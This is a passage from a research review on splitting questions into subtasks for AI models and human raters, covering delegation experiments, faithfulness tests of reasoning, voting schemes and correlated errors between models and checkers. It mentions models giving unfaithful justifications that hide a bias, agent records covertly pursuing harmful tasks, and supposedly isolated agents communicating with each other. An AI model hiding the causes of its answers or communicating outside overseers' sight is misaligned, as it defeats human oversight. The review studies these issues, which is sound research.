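Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version on a much larger scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 3,957 questions and 416 raters. Several of these researchers had worked on the earlier experiment and knew how it had failed. This time the model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had to state the overall objective before dividing a question, and had to explain how each subtask served that objective. It could divide unresolved subtasks again, and the rater reviewed the final combined answer. Three people rated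 each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

Groups without help got 62.5% of the questions right, and groups with delegation got 64.5%. With delegation, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the questions that Gemini got right when it worked alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong.

Converting these percentages to questions shows that the two-point average rise includes a loss on the questions Gemini got wrong. There were about 1,450 of these. Groups without help answered about 525 of them correctly, and groups with delegation only about 315, a loss of 210. On the other 2,500 or so questions, delegation added about 290 correct answers, for a net gain of about 80.

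That is a bad tradeoff for someone using people to check a model, because people add value only when they catch its errors. In one of the eight collections, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan. With delegation, their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 84.9%, while they got better at accepting safe ones.

A likely reason is that the model had already filled in most of the subtasks. It answered each one several times, and if the answers mostly agreed, the rater received the result as an editable suggestion. In the largest collection, on cultural knowledge, 96% of subtasks came with an answer, and in 86.5% of sessions none were left blank, so raters were mostly approving the model's work. Agreement among repeated answers is also a poor safeguard against errors the model makes every time, which will look like settled facts to the rater.

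In one example, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art, and raters chose the better of two replies. Reply A engaged with the worry and ended with a question to the user. Reply B opened with general reassurance and then used the same middle and closing paragraphs as A. The person who had the original conversation preferred A, as did all three raters who worked without help. The three raters who used delegation saw subquestions such as which reply was more empathetic and detailed in validating the concern, with "Option B" already filled in at full confidence. Another subquestion was which reply was better overall, and the suggested answer was again B. All three chose B, even though they took between one and six minutes, compared with less than a minute and a half for the raters without help.

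The model favored B, so every question in its list covered a quality in which B did well, and the model also supplied the answers. A rater who worked through the list could still feel that they had considered the matter carefully.

Delegation could also lead raters to an error that the model had avoided. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain Danish film producer, without naming either. The model by itself correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the three raters saw only its subquestions, not its conclusion. Each rater started from a different supposed fact about one of the people, such as a producer born in 1909 or one born in 1863, and ended with a different wrong director. The three birth years constrain one another, so fixing one before looking at the others is little more than a guess.

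Xu's smaller experiment doesn't show the same loss. Delegation left individual accuracy almost unchanged on questions the model got wrong, at 20.5% compared with 19.3%. The model had low confidence on all of those questions, so high-confidence errors were less likely to appear.

These comparisons don't establish that delegation caused the changes. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Eleven people rated the household-robot plans without help, and 43 rated them with delegation. Nobody knows which raters searched the web. Gemini could search the web when it answered factual questions alone but not when it helped raters, so the answers it showed them were not always its best.

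Shi and colleagues found two errors in their data and corrected them before calculating the results above. The condition without help mistakenly included older ratings, which gave it about seven answers per question in one collection, while the other conditions had three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so help appeared to reduce accuracy. In the cultural questions, the program that read the answers had discarded 26% of those from people without help because of their formatting, but almost none of those from people with delegation. This accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on these questions.

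Even so, a difference between the groups of raters does not convincingly explain the whole pattern. Less able or less careful raters should do worse on both kinds of question. These raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they had adopted its answers.

The revised instructions may have solved the problem of the lost question. Both experiments used the same collection of records of AI agents, some of which were secretly pursuing a harmful task. In Xu's experiment, delegation produced wrong answers to all six test questions from this collection. In Shi's, individual raters' accuracy on it rose from 56.0% without help to 68.6% with delegation. The groups reached 71.7%, the same score as Gemini working alone, so the model may have supplied most of the improvement.

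Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them any advice, so that the judgement stays independent. They also cite earlier fact-checking research in which people relied on a model more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

### What the four experiments share

In all four experiments, people could do their own part well while the whole answer went wrong, and the method gave them little chance to notice. A relay player could write correct code that built on a faulty line. A judge could estimate correctly from two quotations and still accept a false claim about the film. Flawless gardening advice could not reveal a malicious link. Most of these failures came from how the question was divided or how work was passed along, which suggests that better answers to the parts would not have prevented them.

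The participants had little or no practice, and most of the trees were shallow. Ought expected people to improve with experience and larger trees, but none of the four experiments ran long enough to test this. People who had spent months learning to divide questions might do much better than strangers who had ten minutes each.

The claim-tree experiment was also the only one of the four that properly isolated people's contexts. Relay players saw the whole problem, and in both delegation experiments the original question stayed on the screen. The newer results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of isolation, but they do show that people who see the whole question can still get the answer wrong if the subtasks mislead them.

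All four also used questions with known answers, which were necessary for scoring the results. Most of those questions were small enough for one competent person to answer alone, whereas decomposition is meant for questions too large for that.

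## Language models that answer subquestions in separate contexts

Ought put a lot of effort into isolating people, but many judges in its film-review experiment still worked on several steps of the same argument. Language models are easier to isolate because a model carries nothing over from one call (a request and its reply) to the next. The programmer decides exactly which text the model receives each time, so researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without isolated contexts and measure the difference.

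### One question in four designs

Answering "Did the band The Shins form before the band Paramore?" takes two facts and a comparison.

In the simplest design, the model does everything in one context. It writes "When did The Shins form?" and answers 1996, writes "When did Paramore form?" and answers 2004, and concludes that the answer is yes. The model can see the original question and anything else the asker wrote throughout.

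With separate contexts, one call receives the original question and returns a list of subquestions. A fresh call receives only "When did The Shins form?", with no indication that two bands are being compared, and returns 1996. Another fresh call answers the same question about Paramore. A last call receives the original question together with both subquestions and their answers, and returns yes.

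A subquestion can also depend on an earlier answer. For the question "Who was president of the United States when The Shins formed?", the list might contain "When did The Shins form?" and "Who was president in the year from the first answer?" After getting the answer 1996, the model rewrites the second subquestion as "Who was president in 1996?" and sends it to a fresh model call. It keeps updating the list this way until it signals that it has enough information to answer the original question.

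Many current systems have a lead model that directs workers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, built one in which a supervisor draws a graph showing which subtasks depend on which. For the two bands, finding each band's year would be an independent subtask, and comparing the years would depend on both. A planner writes a short plan for each subtask and an executor carries it out. Both receive the subtask, the results it depends on and a record of their own actions so far. If a search for Paramore brings up the wrong page, the planner revises only the plan for that subtask. The supervisor checks progress after every action and can rewrite or add subtasks as results come in.

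A system can have a lead and workers without isolating the workers' contexts. In the teams Tran and Kiela (2026) built for *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, each worker responsible for a step or subtask also received the original question.

A model can also call itself. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this as a stack of frames, each holding the text of one problem. When the model opens a subproblem, it adds a new frame to the top of the stack and can read only that frame. When it finishes the subproblem, only the answer passes to the frame below. The model would open a frame for The Shins, return 1996, open another for Paramore, return 2004, and compare the two years in the original frame. Any frame can open further frames, so this is close to Ought's tree of workspaces with one model in every workspace.

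Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, have a model call itself to handle texts too long for its context window. Their program stores the text outside the model, which first receives little more than the text's length and a short opening passage. The model then writes code to search the text, split it and call a model on the pieces. To find which of two bands formed first from thousands of music articles, the code might select the articles that mention either band, use a new model call to find the founding date in each, and compare the results. Because a few lines of code can start thousands of calls, this method can delegate far more subtasks than a lead model that writes out every instruction in words.

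### From arithmetic to scientific papers

Some of the earliest tests used arithmetic. The research group EleutherAI asked GPT-3 to evaluate functions that were each defined in terms of others, with some calls to the model splitting a problem and others combining the results. On the easiest problems this raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22.0%, but with two more levels of functions accuracy was only 0.9%. The prompts may have lowered these scores, because the published worked examples for combining results often state the wrong value for one of the functions, although the calculation that follows uses the right one.

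Prompting by subquestions became popular in 2022, as Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) recount in *Iterated Decomposition*. Some methods had the model ask and answer its own follow-up questions, and others sent each kind of subtask to a prompt written for it. Ofir Press and colleagues found that when a model could answer every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. For example, it might correctly give the year each of two bands formed but get wrong which formed first. Step-by-step reasoning lowered this error rate, and follow-up questions lowered it further.

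Reppert's team worked at Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant for answering questions about scientific papers. Ought used the term "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. The team started with a simple recipe, ran it on questions with known answers, and used a viewer to inspect the input and output of every call. When they found the part that had failed, they split it further or rewrote its prompt, then ran the recipe again.

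Accuracy improved on all the tasks they tried, measured on papers they had set aside for testing:

| Task | Elicit's existing method | Best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? (48 cases) | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? (20 cases) | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? (135 cases) | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers (100 cases) | 38% | 69% |

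Most of the improvement came from dividing up the papers, and much less from dividing up the reasoning. The existing method chose one paragraph and had the model answer from it. When asked how well participants stuck to the treatment, it wrongly reported 51 times that the paper gave no information, each time because it had chosen the wrong paragraph. The better recipes processed every paragraph.

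For placebos, Ought had also imitated human reasoning by listing the trial's groups and asking whether any received a placebo. The records of the calls showed that this contributed almost nothing. A simple keyword search scored 94% on whether there was a placebo, but only 10% on what the placebo was.

A paragraph taken out of a paper may not make clear which experiment it describes. Reppert and colleagues had a model add the missing context in square brackets. Compared with the same method without the additions, accuracy at naming the experiments rose from 55% to 65%, but accuracy on questions about how well participants stuck to the treatment fell from 61% to 54%. Most paragraphs on that subject already made sense alone, and the additions introduced confusion.

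People designed these recipes and always had access to the correct answers, so the results show what careful splitting can achieve but not whether a model can split questions well unaided. The results also measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the visible steps explain the answer.

### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in two ways. The reasoning may have no effect on the answer, or something left out of the reasoning may influence both. By 2023, researchers had found both problems in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Models often kept their answers after someone cut their reasoning short or added mistakes to it. They also wrote plausible justifications for answers biased against particular demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

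In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether splitting a question into subquestions helps. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with answering subquestions in one context and in separate contexts. The model they used had the same base as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023. The prompt for each method included instructions and 14 worked examples with good reasoning.

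The test used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections:

- HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. The researchers kept only those with a yes-or-no answer.
- StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that do not spell out the steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.
- OpenbookQA covers elementary science.
- TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

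The researchers measured faithfulness in three ways. One was truncation, in which they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model for a final answer. If the model gave its usual answer after reading only a small part of the reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on the rest.

In the corruption test, the model adds a mistake to one reasoning step in a different context, continues the reasoning from there, and then answers the original question. If the answer depends on the reasoning, a serious mistake should often change it.

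The researchers ran two tests with misleading cues and measured how much accuracy fell. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked what the model thought. In the other, the correct option in every worked example was A. The researchers found essentially no mention of the cues in the reasoning they read, so whenever a cue changed the answer, the stated reasoning left out part of the cause.

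| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without cues | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (higher means more reliance on the reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
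| Accuracy lost when every example has answer A | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | none (a gain of 2.1) |
| Average loss in the two cue tests | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts scored best on every measure of faithfulness and worst on accuracy. The accuracy loss was 4.2 points, or about 50 of the 1,200 questions, and was similar in all four collections. Accuracy was still higher than the 79.7% that the model scored when it saw worked examples but answered without reasoning.

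Most of the fall from 11.3 to 3.6 points comes from the test in which the user suggested a wrong answer, where separate contexts cut the loss by more than half. The test with answer A barely affected any of the three methods, and the researchers attributed the gain of 2.1 points to noise.

A wrong suggestion did more damage when the model answered its subquestions in one context than when it reasoned in the ordinary way. This is the best evidence in the study that the separate contexts, rather than the subquestions alone, protected the model from wrong suggestions.

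Which method is more accurate depends on how often the asker misleads the model. If every question included a wrong suggestion, accuracy would fall to about 65% with ordinary reasoning and about 73% with subquestions answered in separate contexts. Based on these figures, the two methods would be equally accurate if about a third of questions included a wrong suggestion.

Answering subquestions in separate contexts makes a model's reasoning more faithful, but still far from completely faithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer, yet only a third of the answers changed even with separate contexts. They could measure faithfulness only indirectly, because they had no direct access to what had produced an answer, and they tested only one model.

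### Why isolation helps and where bias gets back in

Suppose someone asks about the two bands and adds, "I think the answer is no." In a single context, the model can still see that remark when it answers "When did The Shins form?", so it may choose a date that fits the remark. In a separate context, the remark can affect the date only if it affected the wording of the subquestion.

Isolation can also show that the reasoning helped cause the answer. Reppert and colleagues describe a case where one call writes the reasoning and a second call receives only that reasoning, so the second call's answer must depend on it. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model might have given the same answer without writing out the steps.

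The 2023 experiment did not meet this condition, because the call that combined the subanswers also received the original question. In that call, the model could disregard the years 1996 and 2004 and follow the user's suggestion. A designer can't withhold the question, because the model needs it to produce the final answer. Removing the suggestion from the question first would help, but only if someone recognises it as a bias.

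Bias can also enter through the choice of subquestions. A model biased towards Paramore might generate subquestions about when Paramore's members first played together and when The Shins released their first album. The comparison would be unfair even if both answers were correct. Similarly, in Shi's experiment, the model's list of qualities favoured the reply it preferred. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts does not correct this bias.

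Isolation also does not remove what the model learned in training. If it learned incorrectly that Paramore formed in 1994, it will probably repeat the error in every context. The reasoning inside each call remains as hidden as before. With separate contexts, a reader can see that the comparison used 1996, but not how the model arrived at it.

Answering subquestions in separate contexts filters out useful information as readily as misleading information. For example, a medical subquestion can leave out the patient's history. In a further test, users described their own views before asking about politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored those views would have disagreed with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with separate contexts and in 4.7% with ordinary reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as a gain in faithfulness,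 because the model had discussed the user's views openly in its reasoning. They thought the separate calls did better largely because the subquestions left out those views.

Tran and Kiela describe this loss mathematically. Let C be everything a single model has in its context, M the messages a team makes from it, and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from the full context can't contain more information about the answer than the context itself. The same inequality applies to a misleading cue, so the messages can't contain more of that either. Splitting the question pays off when the messages leave out the cue and keep the evidence.

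The inequality describes what a model could do if it used its whole context perfectly, but real models don't. It also holds only if the messages contain nothing new. A worker that looks up a band's founding date adds information that was not in C, although a single agent with the same search tool could look it up too.

All of this depends on the contexts being separate. Developers need to verify that they are, because METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reported that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other.

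### What newer reasoning models write down

The model in the 2023 experiment reasoned step by step because it was instructed to in the prompt. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 reason at length without that instruction. This gives a checker more text to read, but the text does not always contain the answer.

Tran and Kiela examined the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on questions that require linking four facts. Among the questions that a single model and a team of the same models both answered correctly, the single model's reasoning contained the correct answer for only 62% with Gemini and 74% with Qwen3. These figures may be too low because the researchers searched for matching text, which can miss answers worded differently.

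Sometimes the right answer also appeared in the reasoning but not in the final reply. The single Gemini model lost the answer this way on 9 of the 72 questions that only the Gemini team got right. Of the 124 questions that only the single model got right, the team had found the right answer and lost it on 23. A correct result can also be lost when work is passed between calls.

Part of the problem with Gemini is that users can't see all of its reasoning. When the researchers allowed 10,000 tokens of thinking, the single Flash model used an average of about 1,700 per question, according to Google's software, but the visible text came to only about 360. Someone who checks only the visible text can't tell whether the rest would explain the answer.

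Written reasoning still affects what these models answer. Tran and Kiela replaced words in Qwen3's reasoning with random ones before it answered. With 30% replaced, the single model still did better than the team, but with 70% replaced it did clearly worse. If the answers didn't depend on the reasoning, replacing words in it should have made little difference.

These results show that reasoning models can omit or lose important steps, but they are weaker evidence about bias because Tran and Kiela did not plant misleading cues. The figures on how well separate contexts protect against such cues therefore come from a 2023 model. Newer models might be less swayed by a user's wrong suggestion even without isolation, which would make isolation less valuable.

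### Whether separate contexts still cost accuracy

Reppert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models were still so weak that complex tasks needed several calls. They expected models trained end to end on results to eventually outperform this approach, unless developers built better tools for composing calls. Results from newer comparisons are mixed and depend mostly on the task and on who divides it.

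Teams of models often do better simply because they do more reasoning in total. To remove this advantage, Tran and Kiela gave a single model and several kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. They used four models and two collections of questions that require several facts. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, average accuracy was:

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, working alone | 42.6% |
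| Workers with different roles, all on the whole question | 42.3% |
| Two models that answer and then criticise each other | 42.0% |
| Several independent attempts and a judge | 42.0% |
| Parallel subtasks | 39.9% |
| Steps in sequence | 38.7% |

The teams that worked on the whole question almost matched the single model. Only the two teams that split the question fell clearly behind, by about three to four points, which is close to the drop in the 2023 experiment. The split itself seems the more likely cause, since each worker had only part of the thinking budget and passed on only a short result. Isolation can't be the reason, because the workers could read the original question. The teams that worked in sequence also considered more people and places than the single model and more often drifted away from the question.

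These models had no search tools and worked from short questions. With tools, using separate contexts reduced performance much less. Li and colleagues compared their system, which uses separate contexts, with an agent that keeps its whole history in one context. On HotpotQA, their system scored 73% against the agent's 72% when both used DeepSeek-V3.2, and 69% against 73% when both used GPT-4o. In a text-based science game, the system did slightly worse than the agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 and slightly better with GPT-4o. It also used up to 82% fewer tokens than another planning method.

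Li's team reports a larger advantage on HotpotQA, with 86% of answers correct against 73% for the single-context agent using DeepSeek-V3.2. The 86% counts only the questions their system answered, and it left about 15% unanswered. Abstaining can be valuable, but the higher percentage does not show that the system answered more questions correctly.

Separate contexts are most useful when the material is too long or dense for one. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 by itself, with the text stored outside its context, and with the ability to call other models on pieces of that text. The calls went to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. The scores are out of 100:

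| Task | GPT-5 alone | Text stored outside, no calls | One level of calls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0 (too long) | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Questions about large code collections | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Sorting and counting almost every entry | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing almost every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

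For tasks involving research and code, storing the text outside the model's context brought most of the improvement. These tasks needed only a few relevant passages, which the model could find by writing code. Separate model calls for subquestions mattered much more when the task required reading nearly every line, because the answer depended on what each entry meant, which code can't determine by searching for keywords.

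More levels of calls did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder scored 48 on the counting task with one level and 26 with two. It often made mistakes in the code that managed the calls, and the extra level gave it more chances to make them.

How a model splits a problem can matter more than whether it splits it. On a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts, the newer GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could call itself, and 65.6% when the prompt also included hints about how to divide the problems. But in mathematics, its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% when it could call itself, and adding the hints raised it to 32.0%. These problems had a structure that the hints could describe, which an open-ended question may not have.

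A team of agents can do much better or much worse than a single agent, depending on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same total budget for both. On financial analysis, a team with a lead agent raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. Its workers could look into different sources, such as regulatory filings and news, at the same time.

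On a planning task based on *Minecraft*, success fell from 57% with a single agent to between 17% and 35% with teams, depending on the kind of team. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a task's cases. If so, teams will be worthwhile on fewer existing tasks as models improve, though people will also give models harder ones. The threshold is rough, since their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance. *PACE* (2026), a review of research on this question, lists several other comparisons in which teams of models gain little or nothing over simpler methods with the same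 budget.

Checking the finished work can sometimes improve an agent's results as much as splitting the task. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tested an agent on 104 everyday jobs, such as researching a topic and editing a presentation about it. Its average score was 0.771 with neither splitting nor checking. Splitting each job into subtasks raised the score to 0.804, as did checking the finished work against the original request. Splitting added more than ten minutes per job, compared with about two for checking. Using both raised the score to 0.821, which is less than their separate gains combined, so they partly fixed the same failures.

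The developers of these systems mostly use separate contexts to save space and keep each call focused, and they score the results on accuracy. Someone who needs to know that a user's hint did not produce the answer might accept a loss of four points of accuracy, but would also have to restrict what the workers can see more strictly than many of these systems do. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes teams as easiest to justify when the workers differ, for example in the data they may access or in expertise that someone can check independently. Several copies of one model using the same search engine don't differ in this way.

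## How errors in the parts add up in the combined answer

Splitting a question makes each worker's job easier, but it also creates more answers that could be wrong. Suppose an answer rests on n steps that must all be right, and each is right with probability p. If errors on different steps are independent, the whole answer is right with probability

pⁿ

If each step has an independent probability p = 0.99 of being correct, the chance that all 100 steps are correct is about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000. Small gains in p make a large difference, since raising it to 0.999 increases the chance for 100 steps to about 90%.

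The product rule can underestimate how often every step is right when errors are not independent, because errors that cluster in the same attempts leave more attempts without errors. Two steps that are each right 90% of the time are both right in 81% of attempts if their errors are independent, but in 90% if the errors always occur together.

### Answers that don't need every part

A proof or a long sum needs every part to be right, but many other answers can be right even if one part is wrong. If three surgeons are each independently wrong about a patient 10% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this the cancellation of errors. It requires voters who do better than chance and whose errors are uncorrelated. If the errors are correlated, a majority can be wrong more often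 than the average voter, though never more than twice as often.

Most trees of subquestions contain both kinds of step. The eye-surgery comparison may still be right despite a mistake about one factor, but not if the last step is wrong about what the asker cares about. An estimate that multiplies its parts, as many risk estimates do, is also fragile, because one factor ten times too high makes the result ten times too high.

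### Voting on every step

When every step must be right, a designer can have several workers do each one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that gives a model the same step repeatedly, each time in a fresh context, until one answer leads every other by k votes.

To see how much this helps, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This holds for every such pair of sequences, so the right answer wins with probability

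1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and a task of s steps succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For a million steps and p = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Expected number of wrong steps | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | practically none |
| 2 | 102 | practically none |
| 3 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Voting until one answer leads by four takes about 4.1 votes per step on average, because the votes nearly always agree. Requiring a lead of one more vote allows a task about 99 times as long at the same reliability. Very long tasks are feasible because the number of votes per step grows slowly even when the number of steps grows enormously.

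Meyerson and colleagues describe the estimate as a worst case because wrong votes would usually be spread over several answers, which makes it harder for any of them to win. It is not a worst case in other respects, because the formula optimistically assumes that votes are independent and that every step is equally hard. Extra votes also improve the result only when p is above one half. At exactly one half they make no difference, and below it they make the result worse.

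### A million moves without an error

The team tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a temporary resting place. The player moves one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading models working alone usually managed five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

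Each call to the model covered one move. The model received the strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, and both went into the next call. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. The value of k was 3. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

MAKER also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requested another. In tests, replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter replies. Discarding replies helped mainly by reducing correlated errors, since long replies were too rare for their removal to change the average error rate much. If votes had been independent, the first two would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million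 steps. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Even with the discards, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

The run shows that unreliable steps can produce a reliable combined answer, but under very favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to split the problem. Every step had one exact answer, so software could easily count matching votes. A short program can also solve the puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept all this and describe the run as a test of execution (how well a model follows a plan), not insight (how well it comes up with one).

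Because the team could work out the right move at any point, it could also test several models on a sample of steps, measure p for each, and choose k before paying for the full run. Someone who wants advice on eye surgery has no sample of steps with known answers. In a preliminary extension, agents proposed ways to split a problem and other agents voted on the proposals. The team called the results promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which also has exact answers.

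### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

The assumption that every step is equally hard fails in Checkers Jumping, a much shorter puzzle. Red checkers and an equal number of blue checkers face each other on a single row, with one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two groups by sliding and jumping, which takes 195 moves with 13 checkers on each side. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy and asked for one move per call, much as MAKER does. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few of them.

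A model's average error rate is a poor guide to whether it will get a long chain of moves right, because one move it usually gets wrong can make failure likely. Suppose a model always gets 194 moves right and gets the last one right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 99.7%, and if every move were that reliable, requiring a lead of three votes would solve the puzzle more than 99.99% of the time. The real chance is 23%, because voting on the hard move favours the wrong answer. Requiring a lead of ten would reduce it to 2%.

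Most of o4-mini's errors came in writing out the new position after it had chosen the right move. When a row contained a long block of red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The next call received only this written position, so it could not detect the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors, but they did not test this.

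A remedy called LEAD gives the model a little more context on moves that seem to require it. For each move, the system first collects several independent votes. If they all agree, it accepts the answer. Otherwise, it has the model write out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. It rejects any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then counts each remaining sequence's proposal for the current move as a vote, until one proposal leads by three.

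Looking ahead can help because an error may lead to a visible contradiction a few moves later. The starting point matters too. GPT-5.2 got one of its hardest moves right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. The success rates, over 50 attempts each, were:

| Model and checkers per side | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
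| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers on each side but nearly always solved the longer one with 16. Success depended on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model usually gets wrong, not on the number of steps.

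o4-mini needed to combine sequences from two starting points to solve any of the puzzles with 13 checkers. Without looking ahead, it still solved 28% of them.

LEAD looks ahead only when the votes disagree, which is a weakness when they are unanimous and wrong. In the puzzle with 17 checkers, this happened so often with GPT-5.2 that Pushkin and Abbé had to collect 70 votes per move to get any disagreement. An average solution then took 43.5 million tokens, about 21 times as many as ordinary voting. LEAD can also be less reliable than ordinary voting. With 14 checkers, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B succeeded every time with voting and 84% of the time with LEAD.

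### Different models with the same mistakes

Repeated votes from one model can still help. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which asking a model the same school mathematics problem many times and taking the majority answer raised accuracy by 17.9 points. Voting helped because different attempts went wrong in different places. When a model makes the same mistake every time, the obvious alternative is to ask a different model. This might have worked in the checkers puzzle, where different models mostly struggled with different moves.

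Models' errors are much more alike on questions of knowledge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. As models become more accurate, a second model's answer may therefore become less independent of the first's.

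When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which models were right.

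Some questions defeat every model. A method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to a suitable model, can be right at most

1 − β

of the time, where β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured β for 67 models and found that all of them failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A calculation from how often pairs of models failed together had predicted only 2.3%, so low correlation between pairs is not enough to rule out a failure they all share. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems. For graduate-level science questions without answer options, β was 12.7%.

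The same problem affects a model that checks another model's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁))√(e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the rates are 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both checkers accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' written answers, this rises to 2.1%. If the better checker's errors are all ones that the other also makes, it reaches 5%, and the second checker adds nothing.

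The formula also explains why choosing checkers from different model families is less useful than it sounds. In one comparison, the checkers' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families. With classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly.

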